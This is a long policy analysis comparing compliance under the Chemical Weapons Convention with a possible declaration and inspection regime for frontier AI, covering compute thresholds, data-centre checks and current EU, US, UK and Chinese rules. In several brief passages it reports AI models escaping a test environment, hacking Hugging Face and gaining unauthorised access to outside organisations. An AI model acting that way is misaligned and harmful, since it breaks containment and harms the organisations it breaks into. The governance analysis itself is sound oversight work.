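### What the record supports

The best-supported claim for the system is that routine inspections since 1997 have not, as far as is publicly known, caught a declared commercial plant making chemical weapons. British sites alone received 168 inspections between 1997 and 2024 under the three schedules and the rules for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). But inspectors visit few of the world's OCPFs in any year and rarely take samples, so their record cannot rule out a short or well-hidden violation.

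It is harder to show that the system deters companies and governments from diverting chemicals to weapons. In the 1980s Iraq and Libya equipped their programmes with the help of Western firms. No programme on that scale is known to have relied on declared plants in member states since the Convention took effect. Declarations probably helped, because a company that sells tonnes of a listed precursor abroad now leaves records in at least two countries. But governments also tightened export controls in the same period, and fewer of them wanted chemical weapons. The evidence does not show how much each of these contributed. The system also did not deter Islamic State, which made mustard gas in Iraq, a State Party, during its war there.

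The claim that the system detects secret state programmes has the weakest support. Libya joined the convention in 2004 and admitted inspectors, but the OPCW learned of several hundred undeclared mustard-gas shells only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Syria hid weapons on a larger scale after joining. In both countries, the hidden weapons came to light because the government fell. Russia, whose government remains in place, has still not declared a Novichok programme to the OPCW.

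The OPCW's work in Syria was still valuable, because its chemists recognised from 2014 that Syria's declaration was wrong and held to that view for a decade despite political pressure. They could show that something was missing but could not find it. They also had far greater powers than inspectors have on a routine industrial inspection, including special mandates from the Executive Council and the Security Council, so an ordinary inspection of a chemical plant would be even less likely to expose a hidden programme.

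### Three theories of compliance

Scholars disagree about why states keep their treaty promises. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states intend to comply, and that violations usually result from vague rules, weak administration or a lack of time. They recommended help, discussion and openness over sanctions, which they thought were mostly a waste of effort.

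Their theory fits the routine work of national authorities, where many late laws and faulty declarations come from inexperience, and the OPCW responds with training and legal advice. It also fits Syria since 2025, where the government has told other members that it lacks the money and expertise to fully meet its obligations alone. It is a weaker fit for rich countries that repeatedly file late.

Under Assad, treating Syria's violations as a problem of capacity helped the government to conceal them. The government claimed that the assessment team was there to assist and that the two sides merely interpreted the science differently, which closely resembled Chayes and Chayes's account of non-compliance. For years the OPCW had to respond to implausible answers by holding more technical meetings. An organisation that relies on patiently helping states comply needs a way to decide that a state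 is no longer trying, and in Syria's case that decision took six years.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high only because a treaty requires little beyond what states would have done anyway. They argued that agreements requiring real sacrifices need penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from cheating.

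Much of the Convention's record suggests that states comply when they have little to give up or are under outside pressure. Most of the 193 members had no chemical weapons and gave up nothing they wanted. Syria surrendered its declared stockpile under threat of air strikes, then kept the rest when the threat receded, and losing its vote did not change its behaviour. Limits on trade with non-members, which would have cost companies money, helped persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. The best contrary evidence is that the United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its own stockpile, although no country could have forced it to finish. It finished long after the original 2007 deadline, and the treaty's influence is hard to isolate because Congress had ordered most of those weapons destroyed in 1985, before the treaty existed.

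In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Harold Koh argued that governments come to obey international rules through repeated dealings with one another, which bring those rules into domestic statutes, court decisions and the habits of officials. A government that then breaks a rule must also break its own country's law and overrule its own staff.

National authorities ought to do best under this theory, and there is some evidence for it. Belgian customs officers prosecuted Belgian companies without waiting for the OPCW to complain, and British officials routinely demand figures from hundreds of organisations each year. However, *Bond* shows that domestic courts can also narrow an international rule when they apply it. Complete legislation also guarantees little about what a government does in secret. Russia, for example, belongs to the Eastern European group, all of whose members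 report complete legislation.

No single theory explains the whole compliance record. Assistance helps governments that want to comply but cannot, and domestic law keeps companies in compliance almost everywhere that officials enforce it. If a government has decided to keep chemical weapons, only threats that the OPCW cannot make by itself might change its behavior.

### Whether national authorities carry the treaty's norms

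An authority that only processes forms could still be useful, because the OPCW needs the figures. To uphold the treaty's norms within government, its officials would also have to object when a ministry, an army or an intelligence service wanted to break the rules, and someone would have to heed their objections. There is little public evidence of this happening, but if an official did talk a ministry out of a violation, neither would have much reason to publicise it.

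Most national authorities are poorly placed to keep their own governments in compliance, because they have legal powers over companies and answer to ministers. Even a relatively independent authority, such as Australia's, would have no control over a secret military programme. Indian and American laws also let the government refuse certain inspections.

Syria's national authority under Assad is the clearest case of an office working against the treaty it was meant to serve. It held meetings, answered letters and submitted amendments to Syria's declaration while part of the chemical weapons programme stayed hidden. Some of its experts evidently knew more than they had declared, since experts from the former authority told the OPCW about the site near Aleppo after the government changed.

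The new authority has behaved very differently under the same treaty. Its officials opened archives, took inspectors to undeclared sites and told them about the missing cylinders on the day the inspectors arrived. The officials had been unable to protect those cylinders on one of the country's military bases.

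## What a national authority for frontier AI developers would do

No treaty yet requires governments to report what their AI companies are building. If states agreed to one modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, each would need an office that could obtain figures from private companies, check them, send them to a new international AI body and escort that body's inspectors. Several governments already have parts of such an office, but none has all of them.

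The figures would probably start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this measure because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also call it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Tonnage is a similarly imperfect proxy for the danger of a chemical plant.

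### Who would declare what

A national authority would need declarations from data centre operators and chip owners as well as AI developers, because developers often rent their computers, whereas chemical companies usually own their reactors. The developer knows what it is training and how the model performed in tests. The data centre operator knows how many chips ran and for how long. The chips may belong to a third party, such as a cloud company or an investment firm that leases them out, which knows where they are. Each declaration could also reveal what another had left out.

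| Chemical procedure | AI counterpart | Who would act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing law | Power to demand records, enter data centres and punish false reports | Legislature | Before the treaty takes effect |
| Survey of companies | Search of chip sales, power connections and cloud contracts for unregistered clusters | National authority | Every year |
| Initial declaration | Existing models above the threshold, large computing clusters, stocks of advanced chips | Developer, data centre operator, chip owner | Within 30 days |
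| Forecast | Planned training runs, with site, expected compute, security measures and planned tests | Developer | 60 days before the start |
| Declaration of past activities | Compute used, results of capability tests, places where the company stores the model | Developer | Within 30 days of the end of the run |
| Plant declaration | Location and capacity of each cluster, hours of use, largest customers | Data centre operator | Every three months |
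| Transfer declaration | Sales, leases and exports of chips | Both parties to the transfer | Every three months |
| None in the routine system | Serious incidents, such as theft of a model or a model escaping from a test | Whoever discovers it | Within 72 hours |
| Routine inspection | Visits to clusters and developers' offices | International inspectors, with escorts from the authority | At short notice |
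| Request for clarification | Questions about a doubtful declaration | Another state or the international body | Answer within 10 days |

The deadlines for the initial declaration (30 days), the forecast (60 days) and the answer (10 days) come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other deadlines are shorter than the Convention's equivalents because a company can train and release a model within months.

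Capability tests would partly serve the same purpose as sampling at a chemical plant, which shows what is in the reactor. They would show whether a trained model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. However, a laboratory can identify sarin with near certainty, while a model that fails a test may still do the task if someone asks in a different way.

### A 90-day training run

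Suppose an American developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the run uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

| Threshold | Where it applies in December 2026 | When the run would cross it |
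|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | After 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, where the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" | On day 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, and New York from 1 January 2027 | On day 29 |

The run would end at about 31 times the EU's higher threshold and three times California's. To report less than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to claim that its chips ran at less than 13 per cent of their capacity. The authority could check that claim against the electricity bill, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

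The authority could also calculate the total from the model itself. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 34.6 trillion tokens would need 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the figure from the chips. Inspectors at a chemical plant make a similar check when they compare raw materials with output. But the rule of thumb leaves out some of the later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so the two figures could differ even if the developer is honest.

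If the run is due to last from 1 February to 1 May 2027, the developer would have to file its forecast by 3 December 2026 under the timetable above. In the forecast, the developer would name the data centre and the chip owner, estimate the total compute, and explain how it planned to test the model and protect it from theft. The authority would send the international body a summary that left out the technical details.

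During the run, the developer would report incidents, worrying test results and any large increase in planned compute. The data centre operator would separately report how its chips were used in the first quarter. By 31 May the developer would declare the total compute used, the final test results, and whether it planned to release the model or use it only internally. Under the chemical treaty's yearly calendar, the state would not have to report the run until 31 March 2028, when the model might already be obsolete.

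The authority would then compare the reports. The cluster provides 216 million chip-hours over the 90 days. If the developer's declaration accounted for only 150 million, the missing 66 million would be enough, at the same rate of use, for another training run of about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Small experiments, failed runs and repairs might explain the gap, but the authority would need to see records of them.

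### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors at the cluster could first check a random sample of chips against the operator's list. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors could then compare the operator's usage logs with the developer's declaration. Other customers' work may run in the same building, so the authority would need to agree in advance which halls and records the inspectors could see.

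Inspectors could make some of their checks remotely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and inspectors would learn nothing about the computation itself. At the developer's offices, inspectors could ask staff to run capability tests on the company's own machines, so that no copy of the model had to leave the building.

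The United States already has officials who know how to escort foreign inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US On-Site Inspection Agency accompanied Russian teams around American nuclear sites under the START arms control treaties. The agency later became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also helps receive OPCW inspectors. These officials could handle notices, escorts and equipment checks, but they would need AI engineers to tell them what a visitor could learn from a screen of training results.

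### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union comes closest to having a working system of declarations. Its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that meets the conditions for systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must do this within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. The reasoning, reproduced on Mishcon's *Recital 112* page, is that companies allocate computing resources well before they train a model. In the example, the two weeks could therefore start when the developer booked its cluster, rather than on day 3 of the run.

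Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Alphabet's size, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026), the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

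The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Office started quickly compared with the United States, which took almost three years to send its first chemical declarations to The Hague.

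Its powers are weakest before a company releases a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that it is therefore unclear whether the duties to test models and report incidents cover unreleased ones. A chemical law with this gap might not apply to a nerve agent until the manufacturer offered it for sale. However, the notification rule suggests that the Act does cover unreleased models, because companies are expected to report models that they have not finished training.

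In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

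The Office is also short of staff. The unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a study that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office, and people who work with AI companies can report violations through a secure channel (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The chemical system has no equally prominent channel for plant workers.

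The number of models the Office has to oversee could grow quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models could soon pass 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that dates from 2023. The Commission can raise this threshold without a new act of parliament, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as under review.

An AI treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would fit the EU awkwardly, because the Convention requires every country that joins to have its own national authority, but only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The treaty could instead let the Commission's AI Office act for all 27 EU member states, much as the European Atomic Energy Community, a separate regional body, shares the work of nuclear safeguards with international inspectors.

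### Rules in the United States, Britain and China

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law does not require advance notice of a training run.

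New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law goes further and names both the development and the release of a model as triggers for regulation. But the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin when a company releases the model.

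A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. Days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. This power gives the government plenty of leverage, but it is a poor substitute for a declaration system because companies cannot tell in advance what they must report or when. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

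The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects American chemical declarations and licenses exports of AI chips, proposed a similar system in September 2024. Companies would have had to report every three months on planned training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report. The cluster in the example reaches exactly 10^20, so its owner would have had to report it after adding one more chip. The bureau had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

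Congress could revive the idea. According to Mills, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That maximum is about five times the current maximum for refusing an OPCW inspection.

Britain has the expertise to test frontier models but no legal power to make developers cooperate. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. These agreements can still give it deep access. For example, on 1 December 2026 the institute published tests in which two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December.

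Since 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can inspect these companies and make them explain their training data and methods. But the rules have no compute threshold, and they do not cover models that a company never offers to the Chinese public.

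| Office | What triggers the duty | What a company must report | Can the office compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 10^25 FLOP | The model, within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold | Yes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | Incidents and summaries of internal risks | Yes, through the state's attorney general |
| New York oversight office, from 2027 | 10^26 operations and revenue | Incidents, within 72 hours | Yes |
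| US federal framework | Agreement with the government | Access before release | Not formally |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the company | Whatever the agreement covers | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public service that can influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm details | Yes |

In the example, the developer would have to notify the EU before the run if it planned to sell the model there. During the run, it would have to send California regular risk summaries and report serious incidents to both states. When it released the model, it would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. No office on the list would routinely receive the operator's chip-hour figures, so none could make the comparison that exposed the missing 66 million.

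None of these offices has a legal duty to admit inspectors from an international body. Under existing law, the EU could come closest by appointing the inspectors as independent experts, which would give them access to the model and its documentation but no right to enter a data centre in Texas. The United States would need a law like its 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, with warrants to inspect companies that refused entry.

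### What researchers have proposed

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would judge whether a country had the right laws and could enforce them. The national regulator would deal with the companies and keep their technical secrets within the country. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would spare it the cost of building its own team.

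The national regulator in this plan would have more power than most chemical authorities. It would license frontier models, the companies that train them and the data centres that run them, whereas the chemical treaty requires licences only for Schedule 1 work and otherwise relies on declarations. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies. The paper's example thresholds are 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. The training run described earlier would pass the model threshold in about seven hours.

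Certification would address a weakness in the chemical system, where the OPCW mostly counts the laws and offices that governments say they have. The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would also test whether the regulator got results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. States would bar imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. But outsiders would see little of the companies themselves. The paper cites a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that a lift inspected only by the building's owner would inspire less confidence.

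Belfield's agency would directly monitor individual firms and computing clusters, on the model of the IAEA, and might eventually send its own auditors into data centres. National rules would come first, requiring developers to give notice of large training runs and report on their security, and data centres to submit usage reports. Developers might later need regulators' approval before each large run.

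Belfield would enforce this by barring countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous clusters, which only five to ten companies can afford, and acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites removed that need.

The two proposals differ less than the regimes they are modeled on, and Belfield describes them as points on a spectrum. Both need a capable national authority. They disagree mainly over whether foreign inspectors should ever have access to a leading developer. Trager and colleagues think such inspections would probably spread dangerous know-how, while Belfield would start with remote checks and pilot projects to find out how much could leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to Belfield's approach, since OPCW inspectors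 enter private plants, but a stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen chemical process.

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for an AI agreement from five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, rules that keep up with the technology, and benefits that give states a reason to join. They note that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI body might do the same for countries with leading developers. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme supports their point about verification, although Syria's hidden stockpile shows that even strong inspection powers can fail.

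The proposal that borrows most openly from the OPCW comes from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. States inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms in treaties between two countries, while an international institution carried out inspections under 47 per cent of those in treaties with many members. Such institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

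Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would involve industry as the OPCW does but rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without an accusation from any government.

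The automatic trigger responds to a problem with the chemical treaty, under which no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. But it would need careful design, because the OPCW finds hundreds of trade discrepancies a year, most of them probably innocent. A system that sent inspectors to check every unusual electricity reading would soon overwhelm its inspectors. The treaty data show which arrangements states chose, but they don't measure which worked best.

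### Why the OPCW cannot do the job

The OPCW already has inspectors, secure channels and contacts in almost every government. But its members gave it authority over chemical weapons and the plants and chemicals that could contribute to them, not over AI models. National laws against helping to make chemical weapons could apply to a developer that knowingly helped someone make one, but they do not require the developer to declare its models or let anyone test them.

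Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results or consult the Technical Secretariat before releasing a model. The OPCW can hold chemical companies to rules only through their governments' promises, and no government has made such a promise about AI. Members could amend the treaty to add one, but a single vote against would block a substantive amendment.

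The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, stays within these limits. It warns that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, and that automated laboratories could make suspicious work harder to recognise. It recommends that the OPCW follow the technology, build relationships with leading academic and industrial developers, and run exercises based on real uses. These recommendations depend on the developers' willingness to take part.

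The report's suggestions for how AI could help the OPCW itself are more practical. Software could digitise old declarations, extract the figures and flag inconsistencies for staff to check. This might help most with the trade discrepancies.

National governments could close part of the gap without changing the treaty. The EU already expects companies with the most advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Sofi would also require developers to submit their tests for these risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. A country's chemical weapons authority could advise on the chemical tests, since its staff know which precursors and production steps matter most. Existing chemical law also applies when AI controls a laboratory, so whoever runs the laboratory still needs a licence to make a nerve agent.

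### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

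In some respects this access is more extensive than a chemical inspection. An OPCW team leaves a commercial plant within days, whereas embedded evaluators can watch a project develop and learn whom to ask. A review that METR published on 20 October shows the value of unpublished material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

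However, the company decides whom to admit and on what terms, and it can decline to renew the arrangement. Under the chemical treaty, neither the state nor the company can choose the team for a particular visit or narrow the inspection below what the treaty requires. The comparison with bank examiners is also inexact, because they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change. If METR finds a serious problem, it can publish its findings, but nobody has to act on them, whereas unresolved doubts from an OPCW inspection can go to the Executive Council.

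Voluntary access also leaves out companies that do not offer it, which may be the ones that most need inspection. Other governments have little reason to rely on inspections done this way. A Chinese official would probably not trust an American non-profit's report on an American company, especially if the company had redacted it.

A national authority could preserve this depth of access and give it a legal basis. It could approve evaluators, as the OPCW approves laboratories, then assign them to companies and receive their unredacted reports. The EU's power to appoint independent experts could support a version of this, and the European AI Office has invited people with experience of risk evaluations to sign up for a workshop on embedding evaluators. The same few organisations now work for several developers, so an authority would need rules on conflicts of interest before it relied on their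 findings.

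## Whether the chemical model fits frontier AI

Private companies own the technology in both the chemical and AI industries, so a treaty between governments could bind them only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that 193 states will formally accept this arrangement and that most of them can pass the necessary laws.

No chemical company in the 1990s was selling nerve agents, whereas an AI developer's main product may itself be dangerous. An AI developer's declaration would be more informative than a chemical firm's because it would describe the dangerous product itself, not just possible ingredients, but the developer would also have more to lose from making it. The similarity between the two industries is a good reason to borrow the convention's legal structure, but it is weak evidence that companies or governments would cooperate.

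Permitted and dangerous work also share facilities in both industries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this problem is harder for AI, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Phosgene would be a fairer comparison, since manufacturers use it to make foam. Inspectors can still identify phosgene in a tank before asking what it is for. In a data centre, they would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, which is a matter of opinion as well as measurement. The Convention shows that governments can regulate a dual-use industry, but its inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would.

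### Thirty sites instead of five thousand

The best argument for applying the chemical model to frontier AI is that far fewer sites would need inspection. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections among 5,072 sites, or about one per site every 25 years. If 30 training sites worldwide were large enough to need international inspection, the same 200 inspections would allow six or seven visits to each site a year. The OPCW's 2,223 inspector-days would come to 74 per site, enough for a team of five to spend three working weeks there each year.

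Inspectors could even live near AI sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Posting 30 inspectors at each of 30 AI sites would take 900 people. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, enough for roughly three per site.

The figure of 30 is an assumption, and it could rise quickly. If developers learned to train equally capable models on clusters a tenth of the size, 300 sites might qualify, and 200 inspections a year would reach each one only every 18 months. Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. A 2023 CyberScoop article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, describes how the company Together trained a model on assorted chips linked by slow internet connections. The method worked, but the model was much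 smaller than a frontier model, so the result did not show that the method could compete. For now, the small number of sites would let inspectors avoid one of the chemical system's worst weaknesses, the long gaps between visits.

### No agreed definition of a forbidden model

OPCW inspectors look for signs of chemical weapons, which nearly every government has agreed to ban, but no treaty defines a forbidden AI model or training run. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the bombing of Japan had made the danger obvious, whereas experts in 2024 still disagreed about whether and when AI would threaten global security. The escapes and break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 have made the danger less theoretical, but they have not led to a treaty definition of what is forbidden.

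Governments could start with a narrow ban. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban would depend on intent, as the general purpose criterion does. However, the criterion's test of quantity would be hard to copy, because a developer with far more computing power than its current products need may simply be planning a better product.

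Daley describes another way around the problem, in which the United States and China could agree to declare every training run above a set size and forbid only undeclared ones. Inspectors would then need to establish only whether a large run had been declared, and the two governments would not have to agree on which abilities were too dangerous. The missing definition is therefore a serious obstacle to a treaty that limits AI, but a small one to a treaty meant only to give countries warning of what others are building.

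### Copies, thresholds and the pace of change

OPCW inspectors could watch a state destroy its declared stockpile, and they can find traces of a nerve agent years after it was made. But nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because copies fit on ordinary storage devices and leave no residue to sample.

A large training run is easier to detect than a finished model, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. At 700 watts each, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would use about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day. Power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions,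 and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise the work.

The timing of checks therefore matters more for AI than for chemicals. Daley writes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model have provided "information, not a warning". Unlike yearly declarations and occasional visits, checks during the run could largely answer the objection about copying.

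Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is. A tonne of thiodiglycol yields about as much mustard gas today as it did in 1997, because chemistry fixes the ratio, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some methods also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, with no new training run to declare.

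*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts could lower the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold meaningful, but each reduction would bring in more developers and data centres, so the treaty would gradually lose the advantage of having only a few sites to watch. Compute would work reasonably well as a trigger for the next few years, but poorly as the basis of a treaty meant to last for decades.

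An AI treaty would also have to change faster than the chemical one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities advance in cycles of six to 24 months. Listing the Novichok agents took 27 months from the Salisbury attack, enough time for one to four such cycles. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), both OPCW staff, describe how the organisation keeps track of new science, but its members still have to agree before a new chemical is added to the schedules.

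Better drafting could solve much of this. An AI treaty could let its technical staff change the compute threshold, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. But governments would have to trust those staff with decisions that affect their leading companies, and they have never given the OPCW's staff that much freedom over the schedules.

### Secrets and salaries

A company whose chemical process leaks may lose some of its market, but stolen model weights could give a rival company, a hostile government or a criminal group the whole product, including abilities the developer had blocked for ordinary users. Even if inspectors ran their tests on the developer's own machines, each inspector with access would be another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

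Even harmless-looking data could be revealing. Daley warns that a series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that an adversary could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less information. Other governments will then be less certain that it is complying and will demand more access, which will increase the first government's fear.

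To address this objection, Daley proposes designing each check so that it reveals only what was agreed and the inspected side can see what inspectors collected and kept. The blinded instruments at chemical plants work on the same principle. Nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. The objection is strongest against inspections of developers' offices and weaker against counting chips in a data centre, where inspectors need no access to the model.

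The inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put OPCW and IAEA inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost about as much as the OPCW's entire budget for 2026. That is still tiny for an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a levy on large training runs could cover it. Persuading governments to pay international officials several times what their own ministers earn would be harder. An AI body should at least avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on most jobs, which would send experienced inspectors back to the companies they had inspected.

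### When the state depends on the companies it watches

The chemical model's most serious weakness for AI is that the national authority represents the state, which may rely on its AI companies for military and economic strength. Few governments depended on chemical weapons in this way by the 1990s. Most members of the Convention had none, and the armies that gave them up had other weapons. The political scientist Robert Trager, who later led the proposal to certify whole jurisdictions, told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important for their security and could not replace.

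Officials in an American AI authority would work for a government led by President Trump, who promised on 29 September 2026 to "never stifle" the growth of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading". A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

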